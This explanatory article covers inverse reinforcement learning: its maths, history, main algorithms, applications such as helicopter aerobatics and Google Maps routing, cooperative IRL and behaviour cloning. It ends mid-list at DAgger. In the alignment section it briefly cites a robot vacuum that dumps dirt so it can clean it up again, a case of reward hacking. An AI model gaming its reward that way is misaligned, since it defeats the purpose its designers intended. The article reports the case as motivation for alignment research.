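# Inverse reinforcement learning and its limits: what behaviour reveals about rewards, and the case for modelling what lies between

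## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer what an agent wants from how it behaves. The agent, called the demonstrator, may be a person, an animal or a machine. Researchers represent what it wants as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action according to how good it is for the agent.

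Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gets its name from reversing an older problem, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, and a program learns, largely by trial and error, to earn as much reward as possible. IRL starts with behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI safety, phrase the two problems as "How should I act to achieve my goals?" and "Looking at an agent acting, what are its goals?"

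Inverse reinforcement learning normally starts with a record of decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives some typical cases. A labour economist watches workers choose between job offers. A health economist studies doctors' treatment decisions to find out how they weigh risk against benefit. An engineer records expert pilots so that a machine can learn to fly a helicopter as they do. Such records show what situation each person faced and what they did next, but not the reward, which nobody could see.

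### The decision process

Researchers nearly always describe the demonstrator's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has these parts:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next;
- a reward function;
- a discount factor, a number below 1 by which one multiplies a reward for each step it lies in the future.

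Formal treatments add a probability for each starting state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward may depend on the state alone, or also on the action and the next state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the most general of these forms. They note that one can always average the next state out of a reward, but the resulting reward is equivalent to the original only under one particular set of dynamics.

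A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes the agent's behaviour completely. The agent aims for a policy that maximises the expected value of its total discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps.

Two further quantities do most of the work in what follows. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted total the agent can expect from that state onward. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s now and carries on with its policy afterwards. When the policy is the best available, the two are tied together by what mathematicians call the Bellman equations:

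Q(s, a) = expected reward now + γ × expected V of the next state

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions

Each equation refers to the other, but because γ is below 1, there is exactly one solution. The simplest way to reach it, described by Rawat and Rust (2026) in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to start from any guess, substitute it into the equations, and repeat until the numbers settle.

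Suppose a commuter is always either at Home or at Work and can "stay" or "go" at each step. Going always moves the commuter to the other place. The discount factor is 0.9. One reward function, reward A, gives the commuter 1 for every step that begins at Work and 0 for every step that begins at Home.

A commuter who stays at Work forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10. From Home, the best plan is to go to Work at once. That earns nothing on the first step and then the same 10, discounted once, so Home has a value of 9. The action values follow.

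| Place | Action | Reward now | Next place | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | stay | 0 | Home | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Home | go | 0 | Work | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Work | stay | 1 | Work | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Work | go | 1 | Home | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |

The better action is worth 0.9 more than the other in both places. The reward for the current step is already fixed, so the choice only affects where the next step begins. Beginning it at Work is worth 1 more than beginning it at Home, which becomes 0.9 when discounted once.

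The ordinary problem is to find the best policy for a given reward. For reward A, that policy is to go when at Home and stay when at Work. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the commuter travel to Work and remain there, and wants to find the reward. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the task as finding the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories, given an MDP with the reward function missing. Trajectories are sequences of states and actions, such as Home, go, Work, stay, Work, stay. Reward A would explain this trajectory, but so would many other rewards.

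Skalse and Abate consider an easier version of the problem, in which the observer sees the whole policy rather than estimating it from a handful of trajectories. This idealisation is useful for theory because any difficulty that remains can't be due to a shortage of data.

### Three models of how wants become actions

To judge which reward best explains someone's behaviour, an observer must first assume how rewards produce behaviour. Researchers call this assumption the behavioural model. Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models that Skalse and Abate call standard.

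The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal and takes only actions with the highest value. Under reward A, an optimal commuter always goes when at Home and always stays when at Work. A single recorded morning on which the commuter stayed at Home would therefore be impossible under reward A, although we would want the model to treat it as merely unlikely. Real records contain many such mornings. Rawat and Rust make a similar point about populations. Different people in the same observed state typically make different choices, and a model with one best action per state cannot account for that.

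A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes the costly ones less often. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

probability of a in s = exp(β Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β Q(s, b)) over all actions b)

Here Q is the optimal action value from the table, and β is a positive number that sets how sharply the demonstrator tells good actions from bad. Its inverse, 1/β, is called the temperature, a term from physics, though some authors use that name for β itself. At temperature 1, the commuter at Home takes the better action, going, with probability exp(9) / (exp(9) + exp(8.1)), or about 0.71. This probability depends only on the gap between the two action values. The gap is the same at Work, so the commuter takes the better action there, staying, with the same probability. With the reward unchanged, lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises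 the probability to 99%, and raising the temperature to 10 reduces it to 52%.

The last of the standard models is maximum causal entropy, in which the agent trades reward against keeping its choices as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness: it is 0 for a certain choice and about 0.69 for a fair coin toss. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus α times the entropy of its action probabilities in that state, where α is a fixed weight, and it picks the policy with the highest expected total. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as before, with 1/α in the place of β. The action values, however, are "soft" ones, which come from a changed Bellman equation:

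soft V(s) = α × log of the sum of exp(soft Q(s, a) / α) over all actions a

This is a smoothed version of taking the maximum. With α set to 1, the commuter's soft values are about 12.4 at Home and 13.4 at Work. They are higher than 9 and 10 because they also count the entropy of all the commuter's choices from there on. The difference between the places is still exactly 1, the gap between the actions is still 0.9, and the commuter again takes the better action 71% of the time.

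The two noisy models agree here only because Home and Work offer the same pair of moves. In general they differ, because a Boltzmann-rational agent rates each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, whereas a maximum-causal-entropy agent takes its own later randomness into account. Suppose the commuter can walk to a station with one train line or to another with two equally good lines, and everything else is equal. The Boltzmann-rational commuter picks each station half the time. With α at 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum-causal-entropy commuter picks the second station about 65% of the time, because choosing at random between its lines adds entropy without reducing reward.

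Skalse and Abate also use trains to argue that this is a plausible picture of limited rationality. One of their routes is direct. The other has connections and is slightly faster if the traveller doesn't miss one. A perfect planner takes the route with connections, but a person who knows they sometimes slip up may well prefer the direct train. The entropy term roughly captures that kind of caution.

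### Where the problem came from

Control engineers were the first to study the inverse problem. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), the mathematicians Bellman and Kalaba started from an optimal policy and a set of constraints and asked which criterion functions would lead to that policy. They found methods for solving some simple cases. A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman gave a full analysis for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic losses. Kalman started from a control law, the fixed rule by which a controller responds to the state of a machine, and looked for every performance index for which that law is optimal. He proved that a stable law is optimal for some quadratic performance index exactly when the absolute value of its return difference is at least 1 at all frequencies. This means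 that the feedback has to reduce the effect of variations in the machine's components.

The restrictions matter because, with a free choice of loss function, any control system is optimal for something, even an unstable one. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) pointed this out in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA that tried to apply Kalman's idea to people. Engineers had long remarked that human operators in tracking tasks seemed to be optimising something, but could not say what. Obermayer and Muckler took published mathematical models of human operators and tried to compute the index that each would be minimising. The results were inconclusive. Some of the models did not fit the theory at all, although certain trends were consistent with an optimising operator.

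Economists came to the problem separately. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace bus engines. Rust modelled Zurcher as solving a Markov decision process and estimated the preferences behind his decisions. In Rust's method, the nested fixed point algorithm, an outer loop proposes values for the unknown preferences, and an inner loop solves the Bellman equation for each proposal to predict how Zurcher would behave. The search continues until it finds the preferences that make the recorded choices most probable. Economists call this kind of work structural estimation, because it aims to recover the preferences and beliefs underneath the choices, not just summarise the choices.

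Rust also explained irregular behaviour differently. In his model the decision maker never errs, but sees things that the economist doesn't, which act as small private shocks to the appeal of each action. In the commuter's case, some unrecorded circumstance each morning (a headache, say, or a parcel due at noon) adds to or subtracts from the appeal of each option, and the commuter stays at Home whenever the shocks favour staying by more than 0.9. If the shocks follow a standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, this happens on 29% of mornings, and an outsider can't tell this commuter from one who errs at temperature 1.

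The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the problem its present name in machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998). One motive was scientific, since the rewards of people and animals are not visible and models of their behaviour are hard to write by hand. Another was practical, since a machine that learns a task from a demonstration might benefit from learning the demonstrator's reward. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated the problem formally within Markov decision processes and gave the first algorithms for it. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal.

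Economists and machine learners had been using more similar models than they knew. Kang proves that Rust's kind of model, with Gumbel shocks of standard scale and mean zero, leads to the same equations as the maximum-entropy model with an entropy weight of 1. Given the same reward and discount factor, both models therefore produce the same policy and the same distribution of recorded choices.

### What lies between reward and action

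The equivalence makes it easy to borrow algorithms from the other field, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the demonstrator. No amount of data on states and actions can distinguish an agent that always does what is best given its private circumstances from one that has a preference for randomness, even though the two differ in how their rewards lead to actions.

Intermediate structure is a general name for what lies between reward and behaviour, namely the demonstrator's beliefs, attention, plans and concepts. These affect behaviour along with the reward. Suppose that reward A is correct but the commuter stays at Home on a working day. The commuter may wrongly believe that the trains are not running, or may have lost track of the time. Planning could also be the cause. Under reward A the immediate reward is 0 at Home and 1 at Work whatever the commuter does, so a commuter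 who looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer either action and may choose at random. Or the commuter may not divide the world into Home and Work, and may care instead about something like having a quiet room, which either place offers on some days.

Some research tries to infer this middle layer directly. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, where the reward, usually the unknown, is known. The server wants to win the game, so winning counts as 1 and losing as 0. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, the choice of where to serve reveals what the player believes about the chance of winning with each kind of serve. In neuroscience, *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) presents a method for inferring an agent's beliefs and its internal model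 of the task, and tests it on simulated agents that must catch fireflies in virtual reality with incomplete information.

Standard IRL leaves all this out by fixing the behavioural model in advance. The model has at most one or two adjustable numbers, such as β or α, which have to account for every false belief, lapse of attention and unfinished plan. If a rumour of a strike keeps the commuter at Home on some mornings, the observer can only infer a higher temperature or a weaker wish to be at Work. Even the list of states is assumed, and Skalse and Abate note that the observer generally has to know the states and actions beforehand. Building a more realistic model is hard, because a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would, they write, amount to answering many of the main questions of cognitive science, behavioural psychology and decision science.

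How much the omission matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate observe that when the goal is to imitate a demonstrator, an inferred reward need not be the true one so long as it helps the imitation, whereas for someone who wants to know the demonstrator's actual preferences the truth of it is the whole point. Researchers have drawn five different conclusions about what to do:

- Recover the reward, because it is, in a phrase of Ng and Russell's that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".
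- Copy the behaviour and leave the reward out, since one can learn a policy from states and actions without assuming that the demonstrator is optimising anything.
- Accept a set of possible rewards, and work with everything that fits the behaviour instead of betting on one candidate.
- Model the demonstrator's beliefs, attention and planning along with the reward, so that a mistake doesn't pass for a wish.
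- Learn the person's concepts first, because a reward function can only express what someone cares about if its terms include the things that person cares about.

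## The case for recovering a reward function

One reason to recover a reward function from behaviour is that people who can do a task well often can't say what they are trading off. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving needs a weight for each of these, and although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could write the weights down. They say engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the machine behaves as they want. It is much easier to demonstrate the task, as one does when teaching a young adult to drive, and let the machine work out the weights.

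The Gradient quotes Ng and Russell's statement that the reward function is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task, and presents it as a plain assertion. Abbeel and Ng use the same words but call the idea a presupposition on which the entire field of reinforcement learning is founded. The commuter from the previous section helps to show why people hold this view.

Reward A and the commuter's policy are about equally short when there are only two places to be. But suppose the commuter travels on a road network and has a different destination on each trip. The reward needs one number for each possible turn, plus a rule that the trip ends at the destination. The policy needs a number for each combination of turn and destination, because the right turn depends on where the commuter is heading. If the network has a million road segments, the policy is about a million times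 longer than the reward.

The reward is also easier to carry over when something changes. Suppose the railway closes and the commuter must now change buses at a depot between Home and Work. The old policy has no entry for the depot. Reward A needs one more number, 0 for each step that begins at the depot, and a planner can work out the rest. (This takes for granted that the inferred reward still holds after the change, which is a separate question.)

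Finally, a machine with the right reward can do better than its teacher. The noisy commuter takes the better action 71% of the time and, starting from Home, can expect a discounted total of about 6.4 under reward A. A machine that copied this behaviour perfectly would also get about 6.4, while one that inferred reward A and planned its own actions would get 9.

### Ng and Russell's inequality

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and any method of this kind has to deal with that. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began by describing all the rewards that fit a given behaviour. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state, and that the observer knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy.

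Label the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in each state is action 1. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, P₁ the table of transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The values under the demonstrator's policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, and solving for V gives

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The reward for the current step is the same whatever the agent does, so action 1 is optimal exactly when the states it leads to are, on average, at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition from the Bellman equations in this way. Written out in full, it is

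(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

with one inequality for each state. For the commuter who always goes to Work and stays there, all this reduces to R(Work) ≥ R(Home). Reward A meets the condition. So does a reward of 1,000 at Work and 999 at Home, and so does a reward of 0 in both places, under which every policy is optimal.

To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell looked for one that maximises the gap between the value of the demonstrator's action and that of the next best action, summed over all states. They limited the size of each reward, since otherwise the gaps could grow indefinitely. They also subtracted a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, which favours simple solutions where only a few states have any reward. The problem can be written as a linear program, so standard methods solve it efficiently.

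If the bounds are −1 and 1, this method gives the commuter a reward of 1 at Work and −1 at Home, twice the difference under reward A. If the penalty coefficient is above 1.8, the method gives 0 in both places. The behaviour shows only that Work is no worse than Home. The bounds and the penalty determine the size of the difference, and Ng and Russell presented them as heuristics that could have useful alternatives.

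### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good performance without settling which reward is the true one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. For any policy one can add up how much of each feature it is expected to produce, discounting later steps as usual. They call this list of totals the policy's feature expectations, μ. The value of a policy is then just the weights multiplied by these totals:

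value = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ

Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore equally good, whatever the weights are. So the learner can aim to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, which it can estimate by averaging over the recorded trajectories. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
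3. If this margin is no more than a small number ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

Suppose the noisy commuter again starts from Home, and being at Work is the only feature. The commuter's feature expectation is 6.4. The learner starts with the policy of never leaving Home, which scores 0. A weight of 1 gives the commuter a margin of 6.4, and the best policy for that weight is to go to Work and stay, which scores 9. The algorithm then stops because no weight makes the commuter better than both policies. The user can inspect the two policies and pick the second, which outperforms the commuter. Alternatively, the learner can choose between them at random once at the start, with probability 0.71 of following the second, which matches the commuter's 6.4 on average.

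Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm always stops after a limited number of rounds. They also show that 2k log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² trajectories, where k is the number of features, are enough to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance with probability 1 − δ. For two features, a discount factor γ of 0.9, ε equal to 1 and a probability of 95%, that is about 1,750 trajectories. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, performance falls in proportion to the largest error.

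These guarantees concern performance under the demonstrator's reward, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may never find that reward. The guarantees are useful for building a car that drives well, but they reveal little about what the driver cares about. They also raise the question of why the learner needs a reward at all, which later work on occupancy matching addresses.

### Maximum entropy

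The coin toss is an odd way to imitate someone. A person who goes to Work on 71% of mornings is very different from one who either works every day or never leaves Home, yet both have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that nobody had proposed a way of choosing between such alternatives. Their answer was to choose the most random distribution over paths that still matches the demonstrator's feature counts, so that the model adds no preferences beyond those the features imply. When each action has a certain outcome, as in a road network, this gives

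probability of a path = exp(total reward of the path) / (sum of the same quantity over all paths)

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

To fit the weights, one maximises the probability of the recorded paths. The gradient, which tells the learner how to change each weight, has a simple form:

gradient = demonstrator's average feature counts − feature counts the model expects

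Suppose a driver can take a main road or a side street, and takes the side street on 2 trips out of 10. The only feature is use of the side street, and its weight starts at 0, so the model predicts that the driver will use it half the time. The gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the learner lowers the weight until it reaches about −1.39, where the model also predicts 2 trips out of 10 and the gradient is 0. The problem is convex when outcomes are certain, so there is only one optimum.

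A real road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each road segment, the total weight of all the ways to finish the trip. These totals give the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses those probabilities to add up the expected visits to each segment. When actions have random outcomes, they used an approximation that assumes the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

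They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. After discarding about 30% of the trips as too short, circular or noisy, they trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403 trips. Each model had to predict a trip's route given its origin and destination.

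| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The last two models differ in the same way as the two commuters who chose between train stations in the previous section. Only the maximum-entropy driver favours a turn because several good routes lead on from it. The improvement on the taxi data is statistically significant but modest. Much of the gain over the fastest-route model comes from learning the drivers' preferences, which all the learned models do.

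### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single reward. They start with a prior, which gives each possible reward a probability before any behaviour is observed, and use Bayes' rule to update it from the demonstrator's actions. They model the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational, so an action that is bad under a given reward counts as evidence against that reward without ruling it out.

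Suppose an observer thinks the commuter has either reward A or its mirror image, which gives 1 at Home and 0 at Work, and considers the two equally likely. At temperature 1, each choice to go to Work or stay there is about 2.46 times as probable under reward A as under its mirror image. After the commuter goes to Work and stays there for two more steps, the probability of reward A rises from 50% to about 94%. If the commuter then spends a morning at Home when they could have gone to Work, the probability falls to 86%. Under Ng and Russell's assumption of optimal behaviour, neither reward would be consistent with all of these choices.

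The distribution shows how sure the observer should be, at least if the prior and the model of the commuter are right. It also lets the observer use prior knowledge of which rewards are plausible. Ramachandran and Amir report strong improvements over earlier heuristic methods. However, the method is computationally demanding, because the learner has to work out the best plan for every reward it considers.

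### Classification and regression

Most of the methods so far take a lot of computation because they must solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem each time they update their estimate of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents GenPQR, which avoids this loop for demonstrators who fit the maximum-causal-entropy model.

The first step is to estimate the policy by training any standard classifier to predict the action from the state. The second step is to use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. This reward explains the behaviour perfectly. An agent with this reward has a soft value of 0 in every state, so the future gives it no reason to prefer any action, and it chooses each action with the probability used to define its reward.

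This reward is trivial, of course, because it only restates the policy. To get a meaningful one, the analyst has to add some outside knowledge, for instance by stating what one action, called the anchor, is worth in each state. Economists often do this by setting the payoff of doing nothing to zero, as Rust did for the bus engines. If g(s) is the stated worth of the anchor in state s, the remaining steps are to solve

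Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ × expected Q(next state, anchor)

and then to compute

reward(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, anchor) + g(s)

The equation for Q is linear, and a few rounds of regression can solve it approximately.

In the commuter's case, the better action has a log-probability of −0.34 and the worse one −1.24. If the analyst makes "stay" the anchor and sets its reward to 0 at Home and 1 at Work, the equations give the same rewards for going, which is reward A. If the analyst instead follows custom and sets the reward for staying to 0 in both places, going from Home to Work is worth 9 and going from Work to Home is worth −9. Both rewards produce the same commuter, who takes the better action 71% of the time, so the analyst can't tell from the data which values for staying are right.

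The 2025 paper includes a proof that this doesn't matter for some purposes. If the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, all these rewards, even the trivial one, give the same difference in value between any two policies. Under reward A, for example, going to Work and staying there is worth 9 more than never leaving Home, and the log-probabilities give the same difference. A correct anchor is needed only to predict behaviour after the dynamics or the discount factor change, or to interpret the reward itself. The argument from transferability rests on those uses, so recovering a reward would be most valuable in the cases where the outside knowledge has to be right.

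### Helicopters and road maps

The best-known success of the early methods was in helicopter flight. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) had a pilot fly a radio-controlled helicopter to help them find a model of its dynamics and a reward function. The helicopter then completed four aerobatic manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had done before, including a forward flip and a sideways roll.

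In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) built a rough model of a helicopter's dynamics from 20 minutes of flight data. They then asked an expert pilot to demonstrate each new manoeuvre about ten times, and kept the best five or so recordings. Each demonstration was flawed in a different way, so they treated the recordings as noisy versions of a single intended path, flown at slightly different paces, and inferred that path. A plain average would not have worked, since it can produce a path that no helicopter could fly. They also used the recordings to correct the rough model, whose errors in vertical acceleration had reached three times the acceleration due to gravity in some manoeuvres.

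With this approach, the helicopter could learn a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. It flew whole airshows as well as the pilot, and often better. It even learned "chaos", which many consider the hardest manoeuvre, from demonstrations of simpler in-place flips.

This is good evidence that a machine can outdo its teacher by inferring what the teacher was trying to do, but weaker evidence for recovering rewards, because the algorithm inferred only a trajectory. The researchers then chose a reward that penalised departures from it, and found that a fairly wide range of such rewards worked well. They describe inverse reinforcement learning as a related line of work that extracts a reward rather than a trajectory.

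A clearer case is route recommendation. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred travellers' preferences from recorded trips on a road network with 200 million states, each a road segment. The features included predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type. To make the problem manageable, they divided the world into regions, learned a separate reward for each, and simplified the network where drivers had no real choice.

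They also combined the older algorithms into one. Maximum entropy handles noisy behaviour well but needs a lot of computation, while assuming that drivers always take the best route needs much less but is fragile. Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses maximum entropy for the first few steps away from the recorded route and assumes the best route for the rest of the trip. With no maximum-entropy steps it becomes a maximum-margin method, with one it becomes Bayesian IRL, and with no limit on the steps it becomes maximum entropy.

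Barnes and colleagues measured how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. On car trips worldwide, the learned reward achieved this 49.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed system based on travel time plus penalties, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, for which they had data from only some cities, the relative improvement was 24.1%. They also compared several algorithms on car trips in a smaller set of cities. With the most flexible kind of reward, a maximum-margin method, which assumes that drivers always take the best route, got 46.8% of routes exactly right. The methods that allow for noisy choices did better, with similar results: 49.9% for Bayesian IRL, 50.1% for maximum entropy and 50.3% for the new method. With a simple linear reward, the new method got only 45.5%.

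The succinctness of a reward function has a practical benefit here. Because the system learns a reward rather than a policy, Google can compute the reward of every turn once, store it, and answer each request with a fast search for the best route. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route, which Barnes and colleagues consider computationally untenable in many online settings.

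The trips come from people who were using the app's active navigation, so the recorded routes probably reflect the app's earlier suggestions as well as the travellers' own preferences. Also, a reward that reproduces today's routes may not credibly predict the effects of a toll or a road closure, as Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. They reviewed this kind of research on travel up to August 2026 and found the evidence strongest for planning on large networks, for rewards that depend on context, for inference from incomplete records and for generating daily schedules of activities. Evidence on real interventions and on transfer between networks was still limited.

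### Why reward inference became an alignment proposal

Stuart Russell and colleagues saw a different use for these methods. If we can't write down the right reward for a machine, perhaps the machine can infer it from how we behave. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" before we hand a task to a machine we can't easily interfere with. But people are bad at stating such purposes. In a textbook example from Russell and Norvig, a robot vacuum cleaner earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

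In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) argue that ordinary IRL is not quite the right tool for building a robot that helps a person. A robot that takes on a person's reward as its own might watch someone make coffee in the morning and end up wanting coffee itself. They fix this by having the robot maximise the person's reward, so that it wants the person to have coffee. A harder problem is that IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. It would be better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and let it try for itself, even if the first cups are undrinkable.

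They therefore define a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. Sharing a reward gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the human a reason to teach it. They also prove that there is a best joint plan in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its beliefs about θ, which makes the game much easier to solve than most games of this type.

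A small example from the paper shows why it can help the human to teach the robot. The human wants paperclips and staples, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ. First the human makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02 in total. The robot, expecting this sort of behaviour, concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the two items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that the human values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first step and gains 4.1 on the second. Against this robot, making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

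Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea on a grid where some areas are more rewarding than others. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best area and stays there, which teaches the robot little about the other areas. An instructive demonstration also visits the other good areas. The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration over 500 randomly chosen rewards, using a robot that learned by maximum entropy IRL. They measured the robot's regret, which is the value it lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. The instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate inferred rewards. However, the teacher in these experiments was a program designed with knowledge of how the robot would learn.

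They also varied how rational the robot expected its teacher to be. When the robot expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. When it expected perfect behaviour, too many rewards predicted the same path, so the teacher could not show it which was right. Regret was lowest when the robot expected behaviour between these two extremes.

In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that we should design machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along, rather than put a specific purpose into them. They acknowledge that the best joint plan assumes someone can program both players, which is impossible when one is a person. They leave open how a human and a robot, each adapting to the other, would arrive at policies that work well together.

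## The case for copying the behaviour and leaving the reward out

Many people who use inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward only as a step towards training a machine that acts like the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that researchers judge many IRL algorithms by the behaviour they produce. They ask why anyone should learn a reward if doing so takes so much computation and still doesn't tell the learner how to act. On this view, one should learn a policy directly from the recorded behaviour.

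### Behaviour cloning

The most direct way to copy someone is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, like training a program to label photographs. Each recorded state is an input, and the action that the demonstrator took there is the correct answer. The learner adjusts its policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a

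If the commuter from the earlier sections goes to Work on 71 of 100 recorded mornings at Home, the best-fitting policy goes to Work from Home with probability 0.71. Fitting it doesn't require knowing the dynamics or the discount factor, or assuming that the commuter is pursuing anything, so there is no behavioural model to get wrong. One of the earliest examples of this approach, ALVINN, used a simple neural network to keep a vehicle in its lane. Modern systems use deeper networks, but the principle is the same, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026).

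The largest use of cloning today is in language models. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good answers to many prompts and train the model to reproduce them. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, also count next-token prediction on internet text as behaviour cloning, but add that developers also needed reinforcement learning from human feedback to build robust systems.

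### Compounding error

Suppose we record a careful driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. A model trained to copy the driver can learn how to steer from that position. But sooner or later it will drift towards the kerb, where the recordings contain nothing to copy. There it is more likely to steer badly and move even further from anything the driver did. Researchers call this compounding error.

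Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. On the states that the demonstrator visits, the clone picks a different action a fraction ε of the time. Then

clone's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε

The bound has one factor of T because the clone has T chances to make a first mistake, and another because a mistake can spoil every later step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, since in some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of T.

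A walker on a ridge has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step, and from the first slip onward every step adds a penalty of 1. The expected total penalty is about 4.9 over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200 steps, nearly four times as much. On flat ground, where each slip adds a penalty of 1 and the walker gets straight back up, the same error rate gives expected totals of 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to ask the demonstrator for corrections. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

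1. Train a clone on the demonstrator's recordings.
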